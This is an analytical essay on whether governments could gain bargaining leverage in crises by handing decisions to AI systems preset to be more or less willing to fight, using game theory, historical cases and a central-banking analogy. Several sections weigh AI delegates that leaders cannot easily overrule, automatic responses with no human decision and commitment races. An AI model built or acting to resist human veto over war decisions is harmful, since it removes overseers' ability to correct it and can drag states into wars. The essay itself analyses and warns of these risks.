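# Giving Crisis Decisions to AI with a Preset Hawkish or Dovish Disposition as a Commitment Device

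## Why threats and promises in a crisis are hard to believe

A government in a confrontation with a rival could hand some of its decisions to an artificial intelligence (AI) system that it has set in advance to be more or less willing to fight than the government itself. The rival would then have to deal with the system's preferences. A more warlike system might win better terms, and a more peaceable one might reassure a rival that fears attack. The idea comes from bargaining theory. From the 1950s onward, the economist Thomas Schelling and others argued that a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom of choice. Applying this idea to AI is recent and still mostly theoretical. It is also dangerous because a system that leaders cannot easily overrule may take them into a war they would have avoided.

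In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (1990) define a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. *Version 16* of the International Crisis Behavior Project's data covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, with an average of slightly more than two participants each. The limited time is one reason a fast automated system is attractive, and the chance of hostilities gives a threat its force.

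### A prize of 100

Two states in a crisis nearly always have a peaceful settlement available that both would prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) imagined two parties dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Because war always leaves the two sides with less in total, such a split should exist as long as they agree on the odds, do not enjoy gambling and can divide the prize. Fearon therefore asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one.

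Suppose, with invented numbers, that states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. War gives each an even chance of winning it and costs A 20, so war is worth 30 to A. B makes one final offer, which A can accept or answer with war. A decision-maker's *demand* is the smallest share it accepts instead of fighting. When A decides for itself, its demand is 30, so B, if it knows this, offers 30 and keeps 70. B would give up as much as 50 plus its own cost of war to avoid fighting. A would like a larger part of the range between 30 and that maximum.

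### Doubted threats

Suppose A announces that it will fight if offered less than 45. A loses nothing by saying this, so the announcement has no effect. Fearon proved this for a closely related game, in which the side that makes the offer does not know how much the other side wants to avoid war. If B offered more to states that made such threats, every state in A's position would make them, including those that dread war, and B would learn nothing from them. B therefore makes the same offer whatever A says, and the risk of war does not change. The result is weaker when states deal with each other repeatedly, because a state can then build a reputation.

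German leaders reasoned in much this way in July 1914. On 18 July Jagow, the secretary of state, discounted Russian warnings in advance when he cabled his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador in St. Petersburg that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

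A's threat to fight would fail even if B knew A's costs exactly. If B offers 40 and a war is worth only 30 to A, A will take the 40 whatever it announced beforehand, because fighting would leave it worse off. B knows this, so A lacks *credibility*, the rival's belief that one will carry out a threat or promise.

Nuclear weapons made this problem acute. In 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. Dan Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* how Schelling and others saw that this policy left Washington to choose between suicide and surrender, and that an enemy could guess it would choose surrender. Branislav Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that a threat succeeds only if the opponent thinks violence is likely enough and finds the prospect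 of fighting worse than conceding. A nuclear threat clearly meets the second requirement, but it has trouble meeting the first because nuclear war is so terrible that it is hard to believe anyone would start one.

### Doubted promises

Promises of restraint are also hard to believe. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate for the broken promise.

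An advantage to striking first can make a stable peace impossible. Suppose war costs each side 20 and whichever side strikes first wins three times out of four. A surprise attack is then worth 55 to either side. A stable peace would have to give each side at least 55, but there is only 100 to share. Both would still prefer an even split, worth 50 each, to a war in which neither has the advantage of striking first, worth 30 each. But neither can guarantee that it will not attack.

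To coerce another state, a government needs a credible assurance that compliance will bring restraint, as well as a credible threat, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021). Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) describes an "assurance dilemma": what a leader does to strengthen a threat tends to weaken the promise not to punish a state that complies. Pauly cites counts that put the success rate of US threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on the method, and holds that disbelief in the promise explains many of the failures. In the 1990s, for example, Iraqi leaders defied weapons inspectors because they had concluded that no amount of compliance on weapons would lift the sanctions. Pauly's evidence comes from four disputes over nuclear programmes, so it is less certain that it applies to a short crisis.

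Greater power makes a promise even harder to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it overwhelming superiority. One obstacle is that a penalty large enough to restrain a government today may look trivial beside what it could gain after the shift in power, so an aggressive government could feign restraint until then. Another is that leaders and their aims change. Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise is difficult to make if American superiority is certain, and more feasible if rivals are unsure that it will happen or that Washington would abuse it.

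### Tying hands and sinking costs

A *commitment device* is an arrangement that removes or penalises a later choice, so that others believe an actor will do what it announced. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) supplied the standard way to distinguish a commitment device from an expensive gesture. A leader can sink costs, by accepting a loss at the outset that cannot be recovered whatever happens next, or tie hands, by arranging to suffer a loss later only if they back down.

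The difference shows in A's choice when B offers 40. Suppose A has already spent 10 on moving troops. That 10 is gone whether A fights or settles, so A compares 30 from settling with 20 from fighting and settles, as it would have without moving the troops. The spending can only give B evidence about how much A values the prize, since a state that cared little for it would probably have kept its money. Now suppose instead that A's leader has sworn to the voters never to take less than 45, and would lose 20 in standing by breaking the oath. The offer of 40 is then worth only 20 to the leader, while war is worth 30, so A fights. The leader can accept 45 without breaking the oath, which gives B a reason to offer it.

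Real measures often both sink costs and tie hands. Mobilising troops costs money, but it also improves a state's odds in a war and so makes fighting more attractive. Slantchev therefore treats military moves as doing both at once. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two types: instalment costs, which fall due later whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, and reducible costs, which a state pays now and can offset by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four types raised credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. A decision system that refuses poor offers mainly ties leaders' hands, though the state also sinks money in building it and pays instalments for as long as it runs. If Quek's pattern carries over, a system that leaders could dismiss at little cost would add almost no credibility.

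In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands brings a greater risk of war. Reiter disputes that real leaders act on this. Tying hands reduces a state's flexibility to change course if circumstances turn out differently than expected, and Reiter argues that governments value being able to avoid the wrong war too much to give that up for credibility. He notes that every alliance treaty since 1945 leaves its signatories room to stay out of a war. In *Untied Hands* (2025), a short article, he extends the claim to machines, arguing that states will not let computers decide to start a war, even computers with AI. In his view, leaders avoid many devices that would tie their hands because those devices would work. His evidence is historical and centres on the Cold War, so his view of AI is a forecast based on how leaders treated older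 machines.

### What an AI system could do in a crisis

The *principal* is the state, or its leadership, and the *delegate* is the person or AI system that decides on its behalf. A delegate's *disposition* is its settled tendency to fight, hold out or concede in given circumstances. A *hawkish* delegate is more willing to fight than its principal, and a *dovish* one is less willing. A delegate with a demand of 45 is therefore hawkish for A, whose own demand is 30, but would be dovish for a state that held out for 60.

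The lightest role for an AI is adviser. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, put a hypothetical AI assistant before a group of experts working through a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan. The experts wanted to know how the system reached its recommendations, and they weighed these against the recommendations of the people at the table. A hawkish AI adviser may well sway leaders. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, warn of automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. But leaders remain free to ignore the adviser at the moment of choice, so a rival who knows this has little reason to treat its disposition as the state's.

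An AI negotiator, which would receive B's offers and reply to them, is closer to the decision. Whether it binds A depends on its authority. If A's leaders can overrule its refusal without penalty, B can offer them 35 directly, and they will accept.

The disposition starts to bind the state under a *human veto*, where the system's choice takes effect unless officials halt or reverse it, and doing so carries some penalty for them. If they do nothing, they get the war or settlement the system chose. The larger the penalty for a veto, the more tightly the disposition binds the state. Hammond and colleagues list keeping humans in the loop among the remedies for rigid and mistaken commitments, but it also loosens commitments the state wanted.

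The most extreme option is an automatic response, with no human decision between the trigger and the act. Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could enter decisions to go to war: automated self-defence, and decision support that leaves people as the final arbiters. Their examples of automated self-defence are automated replies to cyberattacks and encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, either of which could in effect leave a machine to start a war. Governments including those of the United States and China have said that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but many other decisions fall outside those statements.

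Chivvis and Kavanagh also tested this case. In their workshop, experts received intelligence that China had taken the human out of its decision loop. A state might do this, and make it known, to tie its own hands and show that it was willing to escalate. But the experts could not tell whether a human or a machine had chosen China's actions, and so found its intentions harder to read. A single workshop cannot show how governments would react, but this one suggests that removing the human does not by itself convince a rival.

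### Choosing a delegate unlike oneself

In *strategic delegation*, a principal chooses a delegate whose preferences differ from its own in order to change a rival's behaviour. This reverses the ordinary advice to pick an agent who shares one's aims. A client, for example, wants a lawyer who will pursue the client's interest, and uses fees and supervision to close whatever gap remains. Developers of AI systems mostly seek the same match, which they call alignment. Schelling counted delegation among the ways of binding oneself, and a university lecture outline, *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, lists it alongside burning one's bridges as a way to reduce one's freedom of action.

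The device can work on B only if the delegate differs from A, because a delegate whose demand is also 30 will get an offer of 30. B must also be able to see the difference. If A installs a delegate with a demand of 45 and B, unaware of it, offers 30, the two states go to war. War is worth 30 to A, the same as the offer, so A gains nothing and B is worse off.

A's leaders must find the delegate hard to replace. Otherwise B can offer 40 and wait for them to switch the system off and accept, which they would gladly do. The delegate must also behave as specified, both when B meets its demand and when B falls short. If it sometimes settles for 35, B has a reason to offer 35. If it sometimes fights even when B offers 45, A gets a war worth 30 instead of the 45, and B has less reason to concede because a concession may not prevent war.

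## How a delegate with other preferences changes what the rival does

In 1960 Schelling analyzed a small game in which a player does better by giving away its move. The main players, Row and Column, are named for their places in a table of payoffs. A third party makes no decisions at first but receives a payoff that depends on what Row and Column do.

| | Column goes left | Column goes right |
|---|---|---|
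| The reply is up | Row 5, Column 3, third party 2 | Row 0, Column 2, third party 1 |
| The reply is down | Row 0, Column 4, third party 1 | Row 1, Column 5, third party 0 |

Column moves first, and Row sees the move before replying. If Column goes left, Row goes up, since 5 is better than 0, and Column gets 3. If Column goes right, Row goes down, since 1 is better than 0, and Column gets 5. Column can work this out in advance, so it goes right and Row ends with 1. Row would like to threaten to go up if Column goes right, which would leave Column with only 2. But Column knows that carrying out the threat would leave Row with 0 instead of 1.

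Now suppose Row hands its reply to the third party and gives up any right to take it back. The third party prefers up whatever Column does, because up gives it 2 instead of 1 after a move to the left, and 1 instead of 0 after a move to the right. Column therefore gets 3 by going left and 2 by going right, so it goes left and Row gets 5. Even if Row has to pay the third party's winnings itself, it is left with 3, compared with 1 if it had kept the move.

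The third party in this game is perfectly rational and not especially fierce. It helps Row because it would respond differently than Row would if Column went right. That difference keeps Column from going right, so Row never suffers the consequences of the third party's response. If Column went right by mistake, Row would get 0.

The handover has to be final, because Row would gain by taking back the reply once Column had gone right. The third party must also be hard to bribe, because Column could go right and offer it slightly more than 1 to answer with down. The third party would gain by accepting, and Column would keep almost 4 instead of 3.

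Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noticed this weakness in a house sale. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with an outsider, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. The seller, who can see the bet, now does best to accept $16,000. But because the outsider would collect nothing from a sale at that price, the seller can offer the outsider a small sum to cancel the bet.

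The same essay describes two ways an agent can strengthen a bargainer. The principal can give the agent instructions that nobody can change in time, and let the other side see this. Or the principal can bring in an agent with its own interests. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next accident. An AI delegate could work either way. A rule to refuse any offer below 45 is an instruction, while a system that has come out of training with a strong aversion to conceding is closer to an agent with its own interests.

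### Binding oneself first

Schelling's game has a fixed order of play, but a crisis often does not, and each side may hope that the other will give way first. The usual model is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver most wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both.

Suppose that A and B, disputing their prize of 100, must each choose whether to hold out or give way without seeing the other's choice. If both give way, they split the prize evenly. If only one gives way, it gets 35 and the other gets 65. If both hold out, they fight a war worth 30 to each. Each side's best choice is the opposite of its rival's, since holding out against a rival who gives way brings 65 instead of 50, and giving way to a rival who holds out brings 35 instead of 30. If neither side can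 bind itself, one consistent way to play is for each to hold out at random three times in four, so that the other does equally well with either choice. They would then go to war more than half the time, and each would average a little under 39.

If A publicly hands its choice to a delegate that never gives way, B gets 35 by giving way and 30 by refusing. B gives way, and A gets 65. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compared this with the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, which may hold responsible whichever party could still have avoided a collision when the other could no longer stop or turn aside. He wrote that in a confrontation both sides dread, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges matters in its favour and leaves that last chance to its opponent.

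The same step backfires if B has taken it too. Two delegates that never give way will fight a war that gives each state a payoff of 30, less than either would have got by conceding. Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself first, and Hammond and colleagues describe this as a possible "commitment race". They add that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives governments a further reason to delegate to machines.

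### Generals, allies and standing orders

During the Cold War people seriously proposed handovers of this kind. During the 1964 US presidential campaign, some proposed letting theatre commanders, or even officers below them, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Schelling thought part of the motive was "to substitute military boldness for civilian hesitancy", or at least to make the enemy think this had happened. Sending a high-ranking officer to Berlin or Saigon during a crisis hinted at the same thing more mildly. Others suggested giving German troops direct control of nuclear weapons, reasoning that the Germans would be less reluctant than the Americans to use them early in a war and that Soviet leaders knew it.

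Some states have used standing orders to hand the decision to fight to their soldiers in advance. In April 1940 the Swiss army gave every soldier an order stating that Switzerland would fight if attacked and that any order to the contrary should be regarded as enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise after an armed attack, with or without a government order. They were to assume that any order to stop was false, and to keep resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb the country in retaliation. Schelling thought the main purposes were discipline and morale at home. But an enemy that knew of such orders would have had less reason to expect a quick surrender, because threatening the government would not have stopped the officers. Schelling also called techniques of this kind potentially "quite dangerous".

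An ally can serve as the delegate, but it will also act on its own interests. By the 1950s the United States found itself committed to Quemoy, a small island the Chinese Nationalists had held when they retreated from the mainland to Taiwan. Schelling thought Washington might have preferred not to have this commitment. The Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, then moved many of his best troops to the island, from which they could hardly have escaped under attack, and left it to the United States to rescue them if necessary. The move made the defence of Quemoy much more believable, but it also increased a risk to the United States that American leaders had not chosen. A government can in principle set the disposition of an AI system, which it cannot do with an ally.

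### A leader who pretends and a delegate who need not

A leader can try to get the same effect without a delegate by seeming reckless in person. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman about sending tanks to Berlin and added, "Our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues around the table chorused the last word. In a 1965 passage that the Hudson Institute has reprinted, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn used the term "rationality of irrationality" for situations in which acting irrationally, or being expected to, brings a rational advantage.

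Schelling did not want the United States to copy Khrushchev. He doubted that a government obliged to look responsible in its foreign policy could keep appearing impetuous about its most serious decisions. He also thought that a country spending $50 billion a year on defence could afford something less dependent on guesses about a president's temper. Yet he did not dismiss the tactic. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere with a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. The threat fit poorly with Kennedy's own policy of proportioning the response to the provocation. Schelling nevertheless found it "not entirely incredible", partly because announcing such a policy during a crisis must have made the response somewhat more likely.

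This approach is now known as the madman theory. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) describes it as an extreme form of coercive bargaining by a sane leader who feigns irrationality, and suggests that Donald Trump may be doing openly towards Iran what Richard Nixon did selectively and in secret. Research gives the theory only limited support. *Crazy like a Fox*, the first test on a large number of cases, used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness and found that such a reputation weakens general deterrence. *Madman or Mad Genius*, which relies on five survey experiments, found that perceived madness brought limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but also did significant harm at home that may cancel them.

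These findings about human leaders apply only partly to delegates. One plausible reason a reputation for madness fails is Pauly's assurance dilemma, in which a rival has little reason to concede to someone who might attack anyway. A delegate that reliably settles once the rival meets its demand avoids this problem. The backlash at home may apply more directly, since voters who dislike a reckless leader may also dislike one who puts a hawkish AI in charge.

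A delegate also has less to fake than a leader does. Schelling observed in 1956 that it is easier to prove something true than something false, so a bargainer who wants to be believed about a limit should make the limit real. A leader who plays the madman must keep up the act with allies and voters and in every other negotiation. A delegate can have a disposition that the principal wants but lacks, and can have it for one decision only.

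### Holding out for 70

The possible gain is clearest when A knows exactly what war would cost B. If war would cost B 20, the same as A, B will give up as much as 70 to avoid it, but B still offers only 30 when A decides for itself.

Now A installs a delegate that demands 70. B can see what the delegate will do, and nobody can remove it. If B offers 70, it keeps 30. If it offers less, the delegate refuses and there is a war, which is worth 30 to B. B is indifferent, and the usual assumption is that it settles, so A gets 70 without a war. The result barely depends on this assumption, since a demand of 69 would give B a clear reason to settle.

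| Delegate's demand | What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, the same as A's own | B offers 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 45 | B offers 45 | 45 | 55 |
| 70 | B offers 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 75 | B refuses to pay, and they fight | 30 | 30 |

The delegate never fights in the first three rows. As with Row's third party, its willingness to fight matters only because it affects B's calculation. The gain rises one point for each point added to the demand, up to a demand of 70, and disappears above that. A can demand the full 70 only because it knows B's costs. If it had to guess them, 70 could easily be too high.

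The gain also depends on who makes the last offer. If A made it, A would ask for 70 itself and B would accept, so the delegate would add nothing. A hawkish delegate therefore most helps a state that would otherwise have to accept whatever its rival proposed.

A delegate demands what war is worth to it, so a demand of 70 requires unusual tastes or beliefs. A delegate that shared A's view of the odds but cared nothing about the costs of war would demand only 50. To demand 70, it would have to enjoy fighting enough to value the war itself at another 20, or count the costs as A does but believe it would win nine times out of ten. Few generals want war that much, and one who overrated the chances so badly would be dangerous in any war that did break out. A programmer can instead give an AI the correct odds and costs, along with a rule to refuse anything below 70.

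### Bargaining through agents

Most negotiations involve more than one offer, and economists often predict their result with the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the settlement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each measured against what that side would get if the talks failed. This favours the side that minds the risk of failure less.

An example in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) reduces to two people dividing goods. One values a share *x* at √*x*, and the other values a share at face value. The first is risk-averse, valuing a certain half at about 0.71 and an even chance of everything at only 0.5. The Nash solution gives the first person the share that maximises √*x* × (1 − *x*), which is one third. If an agent who values shares at face value represents the first person, the product becomes *x* × (1 − *x*) and the share rises to one half.

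Crawford and Varian asked in 1979 what happens when both bargainers can misstate their preferences in this way. As Gómez explains, each does best to claim as little aversion to risk as the rules allow, whatever the other claims, and they end up dividing a single good equally. Crawford and Varian did not discuss delegation, but an agent who really has the claimed preferences would have the same effect as a false claim, so under their model the best delegate is one who is indifferent to risk.

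The result holds only because nobody in the model may claim to enjoy risk. Gómez drops this restriction and finds that many outcomes are possible and that whoever commits first has an advantage. In the example, the risk-averse person's share can be anything from a quarter to a half. If the two sides' claims leave no compromise acceptable to both, a coin toss gives everything to one of them. The person who commits first can push the other down to a share worth no more than the coin toss, just as A's delegate could push B down to a settlement worth no more than war.

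Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, modeled two parties who choose their negotiators at the same time and then have them bargain. In the main case, each party picks a negotiator whose tastes differ from its own, unless the two parties have identical tastes. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose. They can never both gain, because the Nash solution they would reach by bargaining directly already leaves no settlement that both would prefer. Because the parties divide two goods, negotiators whose tastes differ from their principals' may leave each principal with the wrong mixture, a loss that is impossible when there is only one good to share.

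Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, added the question of who decides when talks fail. In this model, two nations each divide a budget between something private, such as health care, and something that benefits both, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions. Each nation alone spends too little on the shared good, so both gain from an agreement. Each nation's leader chooses an agent to negotiate. Under what Segendorff calls weak delegation, the leaders take back the decision if the talks fail. Under strong delegation, the agent also decides what the nation does after the talks fail.

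The following figures are for two leaders with the same taste for the private good, 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Agent's taste for the private good | Part of the budget spent on the shared good | Value to each leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | no agent | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Leaders negotiate in person | no agent | 0.90 | 1.34 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.22 |

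Under strong delegation, a leader gains by choosing an agent who cares less about the shared good. This agent would contribute little if the talks failed, so the other nation's agent agrees to contribute more to avoid that. The tactic benefits a nation that uses it alone. When both nations use it, both agents care little about the shared good, and the nations spend less on it than if they had never negotiated. Segendorff compares the leaders' position to the prisoners' dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. In a second essay in the collection, the leaders choose how much power to give their agents, and they give them full power.

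An AI system that only negotiates, while leaders decide whether to fight if it fails to reach a deal, resembles Segendorff's weak delegation, and one that also controls the military response resembles strong delegation. Segendorff's reasoning about authority applies to a crisis too, though the numbers do not, because a breakdown in the model means lower spending and not a war. A delegate can frighten the other side because it controls what happens after a refusal, but that same control makes the outcome so poor when both sides delegate. A gained 40 in the earlier example because its rival had no hawkish delegate of its own.

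### What an AI delegate adds

A human delegate has a career, a family and a fear of dying, so even a general who is bold by tradition may be open to bribes, threats or second thoughts. An AI system has none of these concerns unless its developers build them in. Without them, Column's bribe to the third party would not work, and a rival could not frighten the system with personal punishment.

Some experimental evidence on programmed agents fits this picture. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes delegation to autonomous agents as a form of behavioural commitment. People who have delegated cannot change course during the game, so their emotional reactions to the other players matter less. But the review also reports that people on average behave more fairly in bargaining games when they act through a programmed agent, even though they could use the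 agent to drive a harder bargain. Governments in a crisis may well choose differently, but the finding is a reason not to assume that everyone who can appoint a hawkish delegate will do so.

The missing concerns can also make an AI delegate less useful. An insurance company's threat to sue is believable because the company has a reputation to protect, and a rival can judge a general from a long record of service. A new AI system has no such record, and its developers can change it overnight. Fear might also make a general who would fight over a border district back down if the war threatened to destroy the country, but a system with a fixed demand of 70 would not, unless someone had included that exception.

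An AI system may also lack settled preferences. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that systems based on neural networks may behave differently in different contexts or have preferences that are not transitive. For example, a system might choose a settlement over war, war over a ceasefire, and a ceasefire over the settlement. Schelling's third party helps Row only because it goes up every time, but a delegate with non-transitive preferences has no single demand, so B could not work out what to offer it.

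The same work treats a difference in values as a drawback that a principal may accept if the agent is competent enough to make up for it. It also shows that handing over every decision is worthwhile only if the agent's values are nearly identical to the principal's. A state that picks a delegate for its different values therefore has reason to give it a narrow task. A system that differs from A about which offers to refuse can win A a larger share. If the same system also chose the targets or decided when to stop fighting, its different values would leave A worse off in decisions where B had nothing left to concede.

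## How hawkish the delegate should be: the lesson of the conservative central banker

If A knows exactly what war would cost B, A does best with a delegate that demands 70. Governments rarely know this, and demanding slightly too much leads to war instead of a concession. Economists have studied a similar problem in central banking, where many governments hand control of interest rates to officials who dislike inflation more than the government does. A well-known model shows how much stricter those officials should be.

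### Inflation that nobody wants

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can reach a poor result by choosing the best available action at every moment. One of its examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once the houses exist, its best choice is to build dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build. A law against building on the plain would stop them, but a vow never to build levees would not, because they would expect the government to relent.

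Governments face the same problem with inflation. When prices rise faster than people expected, firms tend to produce and hire more for a while, so a government that wants more output has a reason to cause unexpected inflation. Suppose output rises one point above its normal level for each point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. Society wants output one point above normal and zero inflation. Its loss is the square of output's shortfall from this target plus the square of inflation.

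If the government promises zero inflation and keeps its word, output stays normal and the loss is 1. If people believe the promise, the government's best choice is to break it with half a point of inflation, which raises output half a point above normal and cuts the loss to 0.5. But people who understand this temptation will not believe the promise. They will expect one point of inflation, the only rate that the government would choose when people expect it. The government then delivers one point of inflation, output stays normal, and the loss is 2.

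Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found the same ranking in a slightly different model. Breaking a rule that people trust gives the best result, keeping the rule gives the next best, and choosing afresh each time, which economists call discretion, gives the worst. Discretion does worse than the rule because nothing makes later policymakers take account of how their choices affect what people expect today. This is true even in Kydland and Prescott's model, where policymakers consider the whole future.

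A is in a similar position when B offers it 30, and it too would do better if it could bind itself beforehand.

### A banker stricter than society

A law requiring zero inflation would prevent the changes in inflation that can soften the effect of shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, on output. Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does but remains free to respond to shocks.

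A compact version of the model adds a shock, ε, to the equation for output:

y = π − πᵉ + ε

Here y is output measured from its normal level, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. The shock averages zero. People form their expectations before it happens, and the banker sees it before choosing inflation. Society's loss is

a(y − k)² + π²

where k is how far above normal society wants output to be, and a is the weight it gives to output. The banker minimises the same expression with a weight of a′ instead of a.

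Expectations are already fixed when the banker acts, so a little more inflation raises output by the same amount. The banker chooses the inflation rate at which the gain from a little more output equals the harm from a little more inflation, which is π = a′(k − y). People forecast correctly on average, so output averages zero, and average and expected inflation both equal a′k. Substituting these expressions for actual and expected inflation into the output equation gives y = a′(k − y) − a′k + ε, which simplifies to y = ε/(1 + a′).

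A stricter banker, one with a lower a′, thus brings lower expected inflation but leaves more of each shock in output. Society's average loss is

ak² + a′²k² + σ²(a + a′²)/(1 + a′)²

where σ² is the variance of the shock, the average of its square. The first term is the same for every banker, because none can keep output above normal on average. The second is the cost of average inflation. The third is the cost of the swings in output and inflation that shocks cause. The table shows the results when a, k and σ² all equal 1.

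| Banker's weight on output (a′) | Expected inflation | Share of each shock left in output | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as society's | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.81 |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 1.73 |
| 0, no concern for output | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

The best banker puts less weight on output than society does, but more than zero, for any positive values of a, k and σ². The derivative of the loss with respect to the banker's weight a′ is 2a′k² + 2σ²(a′ − a)/(1 + a′)³. This is negative when a′ is zero and positive when a′ equals society's weight a, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. Society's own weight gives the best response to shocks, so a slightly stricter banker responds almost as well and brings noticeably lower inflation. Compared with ignoring output altogether, giving it a small weight adds very little inflation and offsets a useful part of each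 shock.

Rogoff writes that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation, which in the example is a little over three times society's. The banker should be less strict when the economy is more turbulent. If the variance of the shocks is four times as large, the best a′ rises from 0.31 to about 0.53, closer to society's own weight. *Optimal Central Bank Conservativeness in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling, 2000) likewise finds that the banker should be stricter when shocks are smaller.

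### The record of independent central banks

Few central banks had much independence in 1985, but most do now, and inflation has fallen in nearly every country since then. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, gives independence most of the credit because countries brought inflation down at about the time they freed their central banks. Walsh (2005), in *Central bank independence*, reviews early studies that also link independence to lower inflation. In data from the 1970s, having the Bundesbank's level of independence rather than the Bank of England's was associated with annual inflation about four percentage points lower.

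Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, used an index of central banks' legal independence in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. They estimate that moving from the bottom quarter of the index to the top quarter eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 in developing ones. According to the Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), a European Central Bank study also found that countries with more independent central banks keep inflation closer to its target.

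Other researchers doubt that independence is the cause. Walsh cites Campillo and Miron, who found that it mattered little once they allowed for other differences between countries. Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2020), in *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation*, used newer methods for estimating cause and effect and found no strong support for the claim that long independence necessarily lowers inflation. One explanation, which Adam Posen offered in 1993, is that countries where powerful groups oppose inflation get both low inflation and an independent central bank, and that independence alone would not help a country without such groups. Similarly, if a state's public is warlike enough to appoint a hawkish delegate and keep it, a rival may be conceding because of the public's attitude rather than the delegate.

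The model also predicts that a stricter banker will leave output less stable, but Walsh reports that early studies found no such effect. One possible reason is that real central bankers care about output as much as governments do but aim for a lower level of it. Major central banks do not pursue excessive output targets, according to *Inflation conservatism and monetary fiscal policy interactions*. In the example above, a banker who puts the same weight on output as society does, but aims only for normal output, brings expected inflation to zero and removes half of each shock. Society's loss is then 1.5, which is lower than under the best strict banker. So if the principal can find a delegate that differs from it only in lacking its particular temptation, that delegate is better than one that is stricter about everything.

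The public also seems to pay attention to who runs the bank. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, found that long-term inflation expectations rose after a change of governor only when a government appointed an unorthodox governor for political reasons.

### What a crisis delegate should demand

In a crisis, the delegate's demand corresponds to the banker's strictness, and A does not know how willing B is to fight. Suppose A knows only that war would cost B between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely, while B knows its exact cost. A must set the demand before learning more, and war would still cost A 20.

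If B fights, it can expect 50 minus its war cost, so it will accept a demand of 50 whatever that cost is. It will accept a demand of 60 only if its war cost is at least 10, which is true three times in four.

| Delegate's demand | Chance of war | A's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 50 |
| 60 | 25% | 52.5 |
| 70 | 50% | 50 |
| 80 | 75% | 42.5 |
| 90 | 100% | 30 |

The demand of 70, which was best when A knew that war would cost B 20, now does no better on average than a demand of 50 and leads to war half the time.

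The best demand comes from weighing one more point against the risk it adds. Call the demand 50 + x. Asking for another point gains A one point if B still settles, which has a probability of (40 − x)/40. But there is a 1/40 chance that the extra point is what makes B fight. A would then get 50 minus its own war cost instead of 50 + x, a loss of x plus that cost. The gain and the risk balance when 40 − x equals x plus A's war cost. The best demand is therefore

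50 + (40 − A's war cost)/2

which is 60 when war costs A 20.

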